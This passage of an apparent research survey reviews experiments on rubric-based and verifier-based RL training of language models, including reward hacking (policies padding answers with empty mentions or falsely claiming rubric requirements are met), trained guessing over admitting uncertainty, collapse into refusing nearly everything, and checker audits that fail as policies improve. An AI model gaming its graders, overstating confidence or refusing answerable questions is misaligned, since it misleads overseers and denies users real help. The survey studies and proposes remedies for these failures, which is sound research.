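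Grouping also changes the judge's task, because the judge gives one verdict on several criteria together. If the judge wrongly credits an empty mention, the error adds points to a weighted sum but often adds none in a group whose other criteria fail. Grouping can therefore improve results by reducing the effect of judge errors, as well as by preventing success on some criteria from compensating for failure on others.

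*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the remaining loss in appropriateness under ProRubric as a Pareto trade-off with coverage, but one of its own comparisons suggests that high coverage doesn't require low appropriateness. A model of the same size, trained to imitate a published set of high-scoring answers, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, though it lost 5.7 points on medical exam questions.

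### Domains without a collapse

The paper also trained policies on science, dialogue and writing. Two judge models, which did not see a rubric, compared each policy with the untrained model. The table shows how often the judges preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts. It also shows how training changed appropriateness, which for this comparison was the average of four general criteria, including relevance to the main request and avoiding redundancy.

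| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

In writing, training on the weighted sum improved the answers by every measure. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy, though GPT-5.6-luna only narrowly. Most of the loss in appropriateness came from redundancy. In science, the disagreement seems to be about how much to value completeness. The trained policy's answers covered more of what the questions required, but at most 1% of the ones DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred passed the redundancy criterion, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

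The edit test partly explains this pattern. Naming an item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points in medicine, 2.4 in dialogue and 1.3 in writing, but lowered it by 0.8 in science. Science rubrics more often require a derivation or a specific result, which a mention alone can't provide. Grouping the original science criteria also helped little, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points.

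The test doesn't predict the improvement in writing. Adding unrequested but relevant material raised the reward by 18.9 points in writing, about as much as in dialogue, but appropriateness rose in writing and fell in dialogue. The rubrics also differ in length, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains, so four domains aren't enough to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

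### Falling sub-scores and balanced groups

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on chat rubrics and had a language model sort the criteria into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total reward rose throughout training while the communication style score stagnated.

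The dimensions tend to rise together, so the team also used a statistical method, Cholesky whitening, to isolate what was particular to each one. It predicts each dimension's score from the dimensions before it and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores. By this measure, factual reliability and communication style both declined. This doesn't prove that factual reliability got worse, because the difference can fall while the score itself rises, if the score rises less than predicted. The evidence on brevity is more direct, because the policy's raw scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily. These criteria made up a third of the communication dimension's weight.

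Xia and colleagues attribute the decline partly to uneven weight among the rubric's dimensions. To correct this, they apply GDPO's separate normalization to whole dimensions, so that each dimension counts equally. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria on facts and two on style, all with equal weight. Three answers meet 10, 7 and 4 of the factual criteria and 0, 2 and 1 of the style criteria. Their totals are 10, 9 and 5, so the first answer ranks first. Normalizing each dimension's scores across the three answers and then averaging the two dimensions gives 0, 0.61 and −0.61, which moves the second answer into first place.

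Equal weights did not help without normalization. When the team averaged the dimension scores without normalizing them, the late-training score on Arena-Hard, a chat test, was 64.8, compared with 67.4 for the ordinary weighted sum. With normalization, it was 72.5. The team thinks the unnormalized version did worse because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average.

Balancing can't restore a quality that no criterion covers. In chat, the team therefore added the score of a general preference reward model as a sixth dimension. To avoid rewarding the same qualities twice, they subtracted the part of this score that the rubric dimensions already predicted. The late-training Arena-Hard scores were:

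| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Rubric total | 67.4 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric total plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced dimensions plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Balanced dimensions plus the unexplained part of the preference score | 79.6 |

Most of the improvement came from using the preference score at all. Arena-Hard measures which of two answers a judge model prefers overall, so a reward model that predicts preferences has an advantage on it. The part of the preference score that the rubric doesn't explain may also contain the reward model's own biases, such as a bias toward lists, along with the qualities missing from the rubric. Whitening magnifies all of this unexplained part, by about 2.3 times if the rubric dimensions have a correlation of 0.9 with the preference score.

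### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler change. At each training step, they remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from each rubric and compute the reward from the rest. They score all the answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so the comparison between them stays fair.

Dropout adds noise to advantages that depend on only a few criteria, without changing the average balance between criteria. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If every criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. In theory, the added noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion. Yang and colleagues present this argument as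 intuition, not as an established mechanism.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price, for the gold score. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout raised the average gold score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 on difficult medical prompts and from 50.4 to 57.4 on research questions. Dropout reduced the decline in gold score but didn't prevent it. On the research questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it.

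The medical gains are uncertain because almost every configuration had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another. The policy without dropout scored 23.2, so the reported 3-point gain appears in only one of the two runs.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after the other is removed. With 50% dropout, both copies are removed together only a quarter of the time if the removals are independent. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to half. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, but the largest gain again depends on the choice of run. In the other pair of runs for that policy, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

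Xia and colleagues compared their balanced dimensions with dropout on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600. ResearchQA measures how well answers to research questions cover a rubric, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Method | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
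| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| 30% dropout | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| 50% dropout | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Balancing had its clearest advantage in chat and science, where the training rubrics were more lopsided, and it roughly tied with dropout in medicine. This pattern fits the team's explanation. The large lead on GPQA Diamond may be unreliable because that test has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between ProRubric and the weighted sum on the same test ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three pairs of runs.

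The HealthBench and ResearchQA columns are also weak evidence about neglected qualities, since both tests mainly reward coverage. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also improved on coverage while its appropriateness fell sharply.

Even the ordinary weighted sum ended well above the untrained model on all four tests, and its ResearchQA score stayed within half a point of its peak. In *Rubric Dropout*, a model of the same size and family, trained on science rubrics from the same collection, fell from a peak of 63.2 on ResearchQA to an average of 41.6 late in training. The two teams used different judges for both training and evaluation, so it is unclear whether only the *Rubric Dropout* model got worse or the weighted-sum model also got worse in a way its evaluation did not detect.

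### Weighing the explanations

The evidence for judge error is the most direct, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the training judge. In ratings without a rubric, training with the strong judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Their best case was the science policy trained with the strong judge. Even that policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when GPT-5.4, one of the panel's three models, judged them without a rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports an extreme case of judge error, in which a policy learned to claim that its answers met the requirements without supplying the content. A search for phrases typical of such claims flagged 75.2% of its answers. When the same judge regraded those answers under instructions to ignore the claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to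 0.404.

Leaving criteria out of a rubric can also weaken training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the added criterion, which covered addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the user, recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness under the weighted sum. This is a favorable test, because the criterion closely resembles what the appropriateness score measures. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence. Before training, a language model wrote bad answers that passed the rubric and then revised the rubric to catch them. One such answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia. The rubrics barely grew, and the reward remained a plain average. On a chat test that controls for length, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained on the revised rubrics won 24.3% of comparisons, versus 18.2% for one trained on rubrics that a model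 had written directly from the prompts.

Writing a criterion for every kind of unwanted content is hard. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instead divides an answer into units and measures precision, the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and coverage. With equal weights, an answer with 0.8 coverage and 0.4 precision gets a reward of 0.53, and more padding lowers the reward unless coverage rises enough to compensate.

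Uneven weight is the weakest explanation if it means only the weights developers assign. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicates left appropriateness at 25.3. When Yang and colleagues shifted weight toward the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, the gold score ended 1.2 points below that of the ordinary weighted sum. The balanced dimensions worked only with normalization, another sign that a score's spread affects its influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) similarly argues that equal weights can produce unequal rewards when a judge gives graded scores. Even if the judge always scores satisfied criteria above unsatisfied ones, the gap can be wider for some criteria than for others.

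Additive aggregation has good support in medicine and dialogue, where grouping the original criteria or rating them together raised appropriateness. Other papers propose ways to limit how much a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) links criteria in a graph, so the credit for one can depend on others. This would be useful when, for example, a correct dose is worthless because the drug is wrong.

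*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from changing how rubric scores are combined when rubrics are used only to evaluate answers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the training results. Mediocre answers that collect many easy points may be rare in an ordinary sample, but training makes them common if they receive higher rewards.

The explanations can all apply to the same sentence. Suppose a medical answer mentions a blood test without explaining why it is needed. A lenient judge may credit the mention, no criterion penalizes it as padding, and the weighted sum lets that credit offset missing advice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ProRubric alone recovered 10.8 points of appropriateness, the added criterion alone recovered 8.2, and the two together recovered 17.1, nearly the sum of their separate effects. The missing criterion and the aggregation therefore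 seem to be largely separate problems. The policy trained with both remedies still scored 11 points below the untrained model. Retraining it with a stronger judge would show how much of that gap comes from judge errors.

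## Training experiments that reward only verified answers

In mathematics, programming and short factual questions, a verifier makes far fewer mistakes about correctness than reward models and rubric judges. But it doesn't check anything else about the response, including whether the model admits uncertainty, states a realistic level of confidence, follows the user's instructions or writes readable reasoning. Training only on the verifier's reward shows what happens to unmonitored objectives when the monitored one is measured almost perfectly.

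### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero.

A penalty of $\lambda$ points for wrong answers changes the average to $p - \lambda(1-p)$, which is positive only when

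$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. To set a threshold of $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A training reward that gives no credit for it creates the same problem. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, replacing its guess with an honest "I don't know" lowers the expected reward by 0.05, which creates a weak but perverse incentive to guess. The incentive disappears when a question has no answer, but training sets rarely contain such questions, so a model's behavior on them depends on habits it learned from answerable ones.

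### Refusing unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured those habits in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training, all four models refused unanswerable questions less often. One model's refusal rate on a set of unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%.

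The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, on which only a refusal earned the point. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these versions, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. Each cell in the table compares training without the unanswerable problems to training with them.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable math | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Mean accuracy on five math tests |
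|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 52.8%, 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 53.4%, 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 33.8%, 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 49.4%, 47.2% |

The results on factual questions are weaker evidence than they seem. None of those questions had an answer, and all the answerable test questions were about math, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on them.

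Accuracy may have fallen because the mixture also rewards refusing hard problems, unless the policy learns to recognize unanswerable questions. If a policy can't tell which questions are unanswerable and solves the answerable ones with probability $p$, refusing earns $u$ on average, where $u$ is the unanswerable share, and answering earns $(1-u)p$. With 10% unanswerable questions, refusing earns more reward whenever $p$ is below 11%. With 30%, it earns more below 43%, and with 50%, answering never earns more. In the experiments, a 50% share lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model learned to refuse only when the share reached 30%. In a manual check, about 13% of o3-mini's altered problems were not properly unanswerable, so training also sometimes rewarded the wrong refusals.

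Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, tried to prevent excessive refusals. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,600 written examples, then rewarded its responses to a mixture of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. Refusing an unanswerable question earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly named the missing information. On answerable questions, "I don't know" lost a point, while a wrong answer had no penalty. The model became better at refusing and explaining why, and it kept its performance on answerable questions. However, when the model doesn't know the answer to an answerable question, this reward still favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. Even a guess with no chance of being right has a higher expected reward than the best possible refusal, unless the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

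### Refusal as an easy way out

Developers can give every refusal a small reward instead of adding unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) took this approach with models of 2 and 4 billion parameters on medical exam questions and math. Moderate rewards for refusing reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

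In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), the same idea failed for agents that search for information. A reward of 0.05 for refusing led agents trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Early in training, an agent may find the right answer less than 5% of the time, so refusing earns more. GRPO makes this worse because, when every other attempt in a group fails, a refusal worth 0.05 gets as large an advantage as a correct answer would.

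Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that penalizing wrong answers can lead to the same result. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first token either started an answer or refused. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer them, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

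In a control run, the team removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. So in the main run, losses on the hard questions had taught the model to refuse both kinds before it learned to tell them apart.

The KL penalty didn't bring the answers back. Suppose the model answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, and answering earns $m$ on average. The expected reward, including the KL penalty, changes with $v$ at the rate

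$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big],$$

where $v_0$ is the starting value and $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. This factor multiplies both the reward for answering and the pull toward the starting model. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both forces become 25 times weaker. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

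GRPO can also change the confidence threshold that developers intended for answering. If only one response in a group answers the question and the rest refuse, normalization gives it a positive advantage if it is right and an equally large negative one if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The policy then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Che and colleagues point out that earlier successes with this kind of reward used a penalty of 1, for which 50% is the correct threshold. The training sets in that earlier work may also have contained fewer questions that the model couldn't answer.

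The prompt can state the threshold explicitly, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to follow such thresholds and reports that the models largely keep their general capabilities.

### Confidence under a correctness reward

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. It is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

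Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answers to many questions were uncertain. The table also gives averages for six other tests that the models were not trained on.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
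|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness training did not reward calibration, but it reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA because the model's accuracy rose. The remaining error of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, as it would for a model that always claims to be 100% sure. The same is true on the other tests, where the model was wrong 46% of the time. Its confidence also had an AUC of 0.50, which means it was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also found that calibration error fell because accuracy rose, in a 4-billion-parameter model.

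Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, using an 8-billion-parameter model trained on math. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own response. Across five tests, the calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248, but a version of the measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

Their explanation is that a policy maximizes a correctness reward by putting all its probability on one correct response. They go too far when they claim in their proof that every optimal policy is this extremely confident, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward.

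### Rewarding honest confidence

The last row of the HotpotQA table comes from a reward that subtracts a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

When the answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$. Its derivative with respect to $c$ is $2(p-c)$, so the reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right. Scores with this property are called proper. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%.

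If a model honestly states its probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p^2$, so an answer more likely to be right always earns more on average. This requires the correctness term, because with the Brier score alone a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Some other proper scores can favor deliberate errors even with the correctness term. With the logarithmic score, for example, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberate error earns 0.

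On HotpotQA, this reward removed almost all the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. Later results with it were mixed. When Ma and colleagues tried it, accuracy on the 2024 AIME contest was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% after correctness-only training. They attribute the drop to a conflict between the two objectives, but accuracy was 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the three easier tests. Over all five tests, accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 57.4% for the correctness-only model when it also had to state its confidence.

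The form of the reward may explain why performance fell only on the hardest problems. For a given stated confidence $c$, a right answer earns $2c$ more than a wrong one. If the model states 10% confidence on a hard problem, solving it adds only 0.2, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. (GRPO's normalization cancels this effect when all responses in a group state the same confidence.) Giving correctness more weight, as Che and colleagues recommend, would help, since a weight of 2 raises the difference to $1+2c$.

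Ma and colleagues instead separate the two rewards. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence target depends partly on how many responses in the group are correct, which is a less noisy signal than whether a single response is correct. This method reached 60.8% average accuracy with a calibration error of 0.128.

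The calibration reward can also fail to change the stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model still stated an average confidence of 0.91 to 0.93 after 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The team had done little tuning, so this shows only that the method doesn't work automatically. A likely obstacle is that the policy never states modest confidence, so the reward can't favor it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) describes the same obstacle for confidence measured by token probabilities. The model it studied produced no calibrated responses for training to reinforce.

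Showing the model written examples of how to judge its own uncertainty may supply the missing variety, but it can also make the model less accurate. When Damani and colleagues trained a math model on 500 such examples before reinforcement learning, its calibration improved, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Calibrated confidence also lets developers set the refusal threshold after training. Che and colleagues had their models answer every question during training and rewarded both correctness and calibration. They then withheld answers with confidence below the threshold. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added classifier read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show whether confidence stated in words would work as well.

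### Following instructions while reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies whether training for correct answers makes models worse at following instructions. It uses 420 math problems, each with one to three instructions such as avoiding commas or ending with a certain phrase. A program checks whether the response obeys all of them. The table shows the results for four models before and after that training.

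| Model | Follows all instructions | Accuracy on math tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0%, 9.5% | 1.2%, 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0%, 10.5% | 13.6%, 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3%, 8.3% | 18.9%, 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8%, 7.9% | 20.7%, 32.6% |

The declines are 2, 23, 4 and 8 problems out of 420, so only the second is large. None of these models followed instructions well before this training. Imitation training reduced instruction-following more than the correctness reward did. After the team trained Qwen2.5-7B to copy a stronger model's long solutions, it followed all the instructions in only 7.9% of cases, and subsequent correctness training barely changed that figure.

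Long reasoning seems to be the main source of conflict between math accuracy and instruction following. Fu and colleagues trained another small model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions slightly more often than before training (19.0% against 17.1%), but its math accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, its math accuracy rose to 39.8% and its instruction following fell to 14.3%.

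The team suspects that models lose track of an instruction when thousands of tokens separate it from the answer. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model still had much of its ability to follow them, but correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Since a program can check whether a model followed these instructions, developers could also reward compliance during training, as Yamashita and colleagues did in the experiments on combining verifiers.

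The reasoning itself is harder to monitor. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models follow instructions about the language, format and length of their reasoning, and found that fewer than 25% of the reasoning traces complied. The test covers only finished models, so it can't show whether correctness training caused this. Readability also has no agreed definition. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some researchers define it by whether a person can follow the reasoning, and others by how well the reasoning lets a weaker model catch bad answers. Training could improve one and worsen the other.

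### When correctness training helps

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an unrewarded task can benefit when it complements the rewarded one. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a loss in the same 7-billion-parameter model, trained on math with a reward for correct answers. The study measured confidence by how strongly the model favored particular next tokens.

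After training, the model's confidence before it started reasoning was a worse guide to whether it would solve a problem. The AUC fell from 0.59 to 0.32, so the trained model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. Its confidence at the end of its reasoning became more useful. The team sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Counting only the most confident 10% of solutions raised the trained model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the original model's only from 46.2% to 46.4%.

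The way GRPO compares responses could explain both results. Favoring correct solutions over failed ones should help the model's probabilities separate the two. But GRPO only compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't train the model to be less confident when starting a hard problem than when starting an easy one. Counting only confident solutions also helped unevenly, adding 11.4 points on the 2025 AIME, which has just 30 problems, and nothing on one of the other three tests.

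Stating confidence accurately doesn't have to take much effort away from answering correctly, either. When Damani and colleagues told their calibrated model to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, it used 113 tokens per answer, compared with 92 for the model rewarded only for correctness. Its accuracy was slightly lower (61.7% vs. 63.0%), but so was its calibration error (0.09 vs. 0.37), and by a much larger margin. Asking the correctness-only model to write an analysis of uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so the calibration reward mattered much more than the written analysis.

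Two newer methods also improve accuracy and calibration together. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) does so in math and programming by having the model learn most from answers whose outcome contradicts its confidence, such as confident mistakes. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) also trains on the gap between predicted and actual success, and finds gains across model sizes, including on a multi-turn agent task. In both methods, the calibration signal helps by identifying the answers the model can learn most from.

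## Experiments on auditing and updating the checkers

Training on several objectives usually requires several checkers, such as a program for format, a verifier for correctness and a judge model for safety. Any of them can become unreliable as the policy changes. The random audits described earlier catch responses whose reward overstates their quality, but they don't identify the faulty checker. To find it, a team could collect fresh responses from the policy, label each one as an overall success or failure, and measure how well each checker's scores predict those labels. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this test can make a perfect checker look useless because the policy has improved.

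### How a perfect checker comes to look useless

The test measures a checker by its AUC, here the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. One of the paper's tasks uses GSM8K math problems. A response succeeds only if its answer is correct and appears in a box. Suppose a checker detects boxes perfectly, and a share $q$ of the failures have one. If a failure has no box, the checker ranks the success above it. If the failure has a box, the two responses tie. The checker's AUC is therefore

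$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot \tfrac12 = 1-\frac{q}{2}.$$

Before training, 42% of the policy's responses had a box, but only 16% of its failures did, so a perfect format checker had an AUC of 0.92 for separating successes from failures. Training with DPO raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65% and the share of responses with a box to 98%. Almost all the remaining failures were wrong answers in boxes. The share of failures with a box, $q$, therefore rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the perfect checker's AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUC of the paper's learned format checker fell from 0.919 to 0.506, although it still ranked successes above unboxed failures 99.5% of the time.

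For an imperfect checker, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{other}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the checker ranks a success above a failure of the kind it should catch, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is the same probability for all other failures. At $q=0.96$, failures of the kind it should catch make up only 4% of the comparisons, so an AUC of 0.506 is compatible with any value of $A_{\text{own}}$ from 0 to 1.

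The test can even rank a worse checker above a better one. In another task, a policy designs simplified rocket engines that have to be feasible and meet a target mass. A perfect feasibility checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 and an $A_{\text{other}}$ of 0.5. A learned checker had 0.966 and 0.519, so it made some mistakes about feasibility, but its scores contained a little information about mass. At the observed $q$ of 0.97, the learned checker had an AUC of 0.532 and the perfect one only 0.515. The worse checker comes out ahead whenever

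$$q > \frac{\Delta_{\text{own}}}{\Delta_{\text{own}}+\Delta_{\text{other}}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the better checker's lead on its own kind of failure and $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the worse checker's lead on the rest. Here the threshold is 0.64. The format checker on GSM8K never overtook a perfect one, because its scores contained no useful information about correctness.

The checker with the highest AUC is one that predicts overall success, so a team that keeps selecting checkers by AUC will tend to replace its specialists with several versions of one general judge. The false alarm also concerns the objective the policy has mastered, which is often the easiest to check, so it can draw attention away from objectives that really are poorly monitored. The test also needs correct labels for overall success, which a team doesn't have if its labelers overlook missing warnings.

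### Updating a checker after a false alarm

Cieślak and Łubiński tested the ranking problem on Reddit comments that people had labeled with emotions. A comment counted as a success if it expressed neither annoyance nor gratitude. A classifier for annoyance had an AUC of 0.679 on annoyance but only 0.442 on overall success. Adding the score of a gratitude classifier lowered the first figure to 0.570 and raised the second to 0.681. The team searched for a suitable pair of emotions after an earlier pair had shown almost no difference, so the result is more a demonstration than a discovery. A similar test on news topics, in which the team set the mixture of failures by hand, gave the same reversal in all 24 splits of the data.

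The heart-trace (ECG) study shows what happens when a team acts on the alarm. Small language models wrote settings for programs that find heartbeats in ECG recordings. A program succeeded if it found the beats accurately and stayed within a device's limits on delay, computation and memory. Small classifiers, either neural networks or decision trees, checked the device limits. They were perfect or nearly perfect on programs from the untrained models.

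Training the language models made violations of the limits rare. In the four Llama runs that the team could evaluate, no group of programs with both successes and failures included a violation. The team then used the trained models' programs to update the checkers in three ways. The table shows each checker's AUC for detecting violations among the untrained models' programs.

| Data for the update | Llama, neural network | Llama, trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, trees |
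|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New programs, labeled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New programs, labeled for device limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| New and old programs, labeled for device limits | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Updating the checkers with labels for overall success made every checker worse. Using labels for the device limits mostly prevented this, but one checker still got worse because the new data contained too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of programs from the untrained models solved this problem.

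The damage also affected which programs the checkers let through. A team that updated a checker on overall success whenever its AUC in the test fell by at least 0.05 would have updated all four checkers, although none had deteriorated. When the checkers then helped choose the best of 16 programs, the share of choices that broke the limits would have risen from 14.8% to 17.9%, and the success rate would have fallen from 53.0% to 49.1%. (Most of the 14.8% was unavoidable, because some groups contained no program within the limits.) The updates didn't reliably raise the AUC that had triggered them, either. It rose in two cases and fell in two, so a team that waited for it to recover might have kept updating.

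These checkers were much simpler than a language model judging medical answers, and the team didn't train a policy against the updated versions. A program can also calculate device limits exactly, so a real team would have little reason to learn them.

### Testing each checker on its own failures

The remedy is to test a format checker on badly formatted responses and a safety checker on unsafe ones, and to keep such failures in the data for every update. In the ECG study, the added programs came from the checkers' original training data, so the improvement doesn't prove that the failures among them caused it. The Reddit data provide a cleaner comparison. A classifier trained with only eight annoyed comments had an AUC of 0.545 on annoyance. Adding 80 random comments raised it to 0.550, and adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606.

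Finding these failures gets harder as the policy improves. At $q=0.96$, a team that labels 1,000 random failures can expect only 40 of the kind it needs. The team can save failures from early in training or create new ones. *MetaRubric*, for example, deletes the evidence that a criterion requires and checks whether the judge still gives credit.

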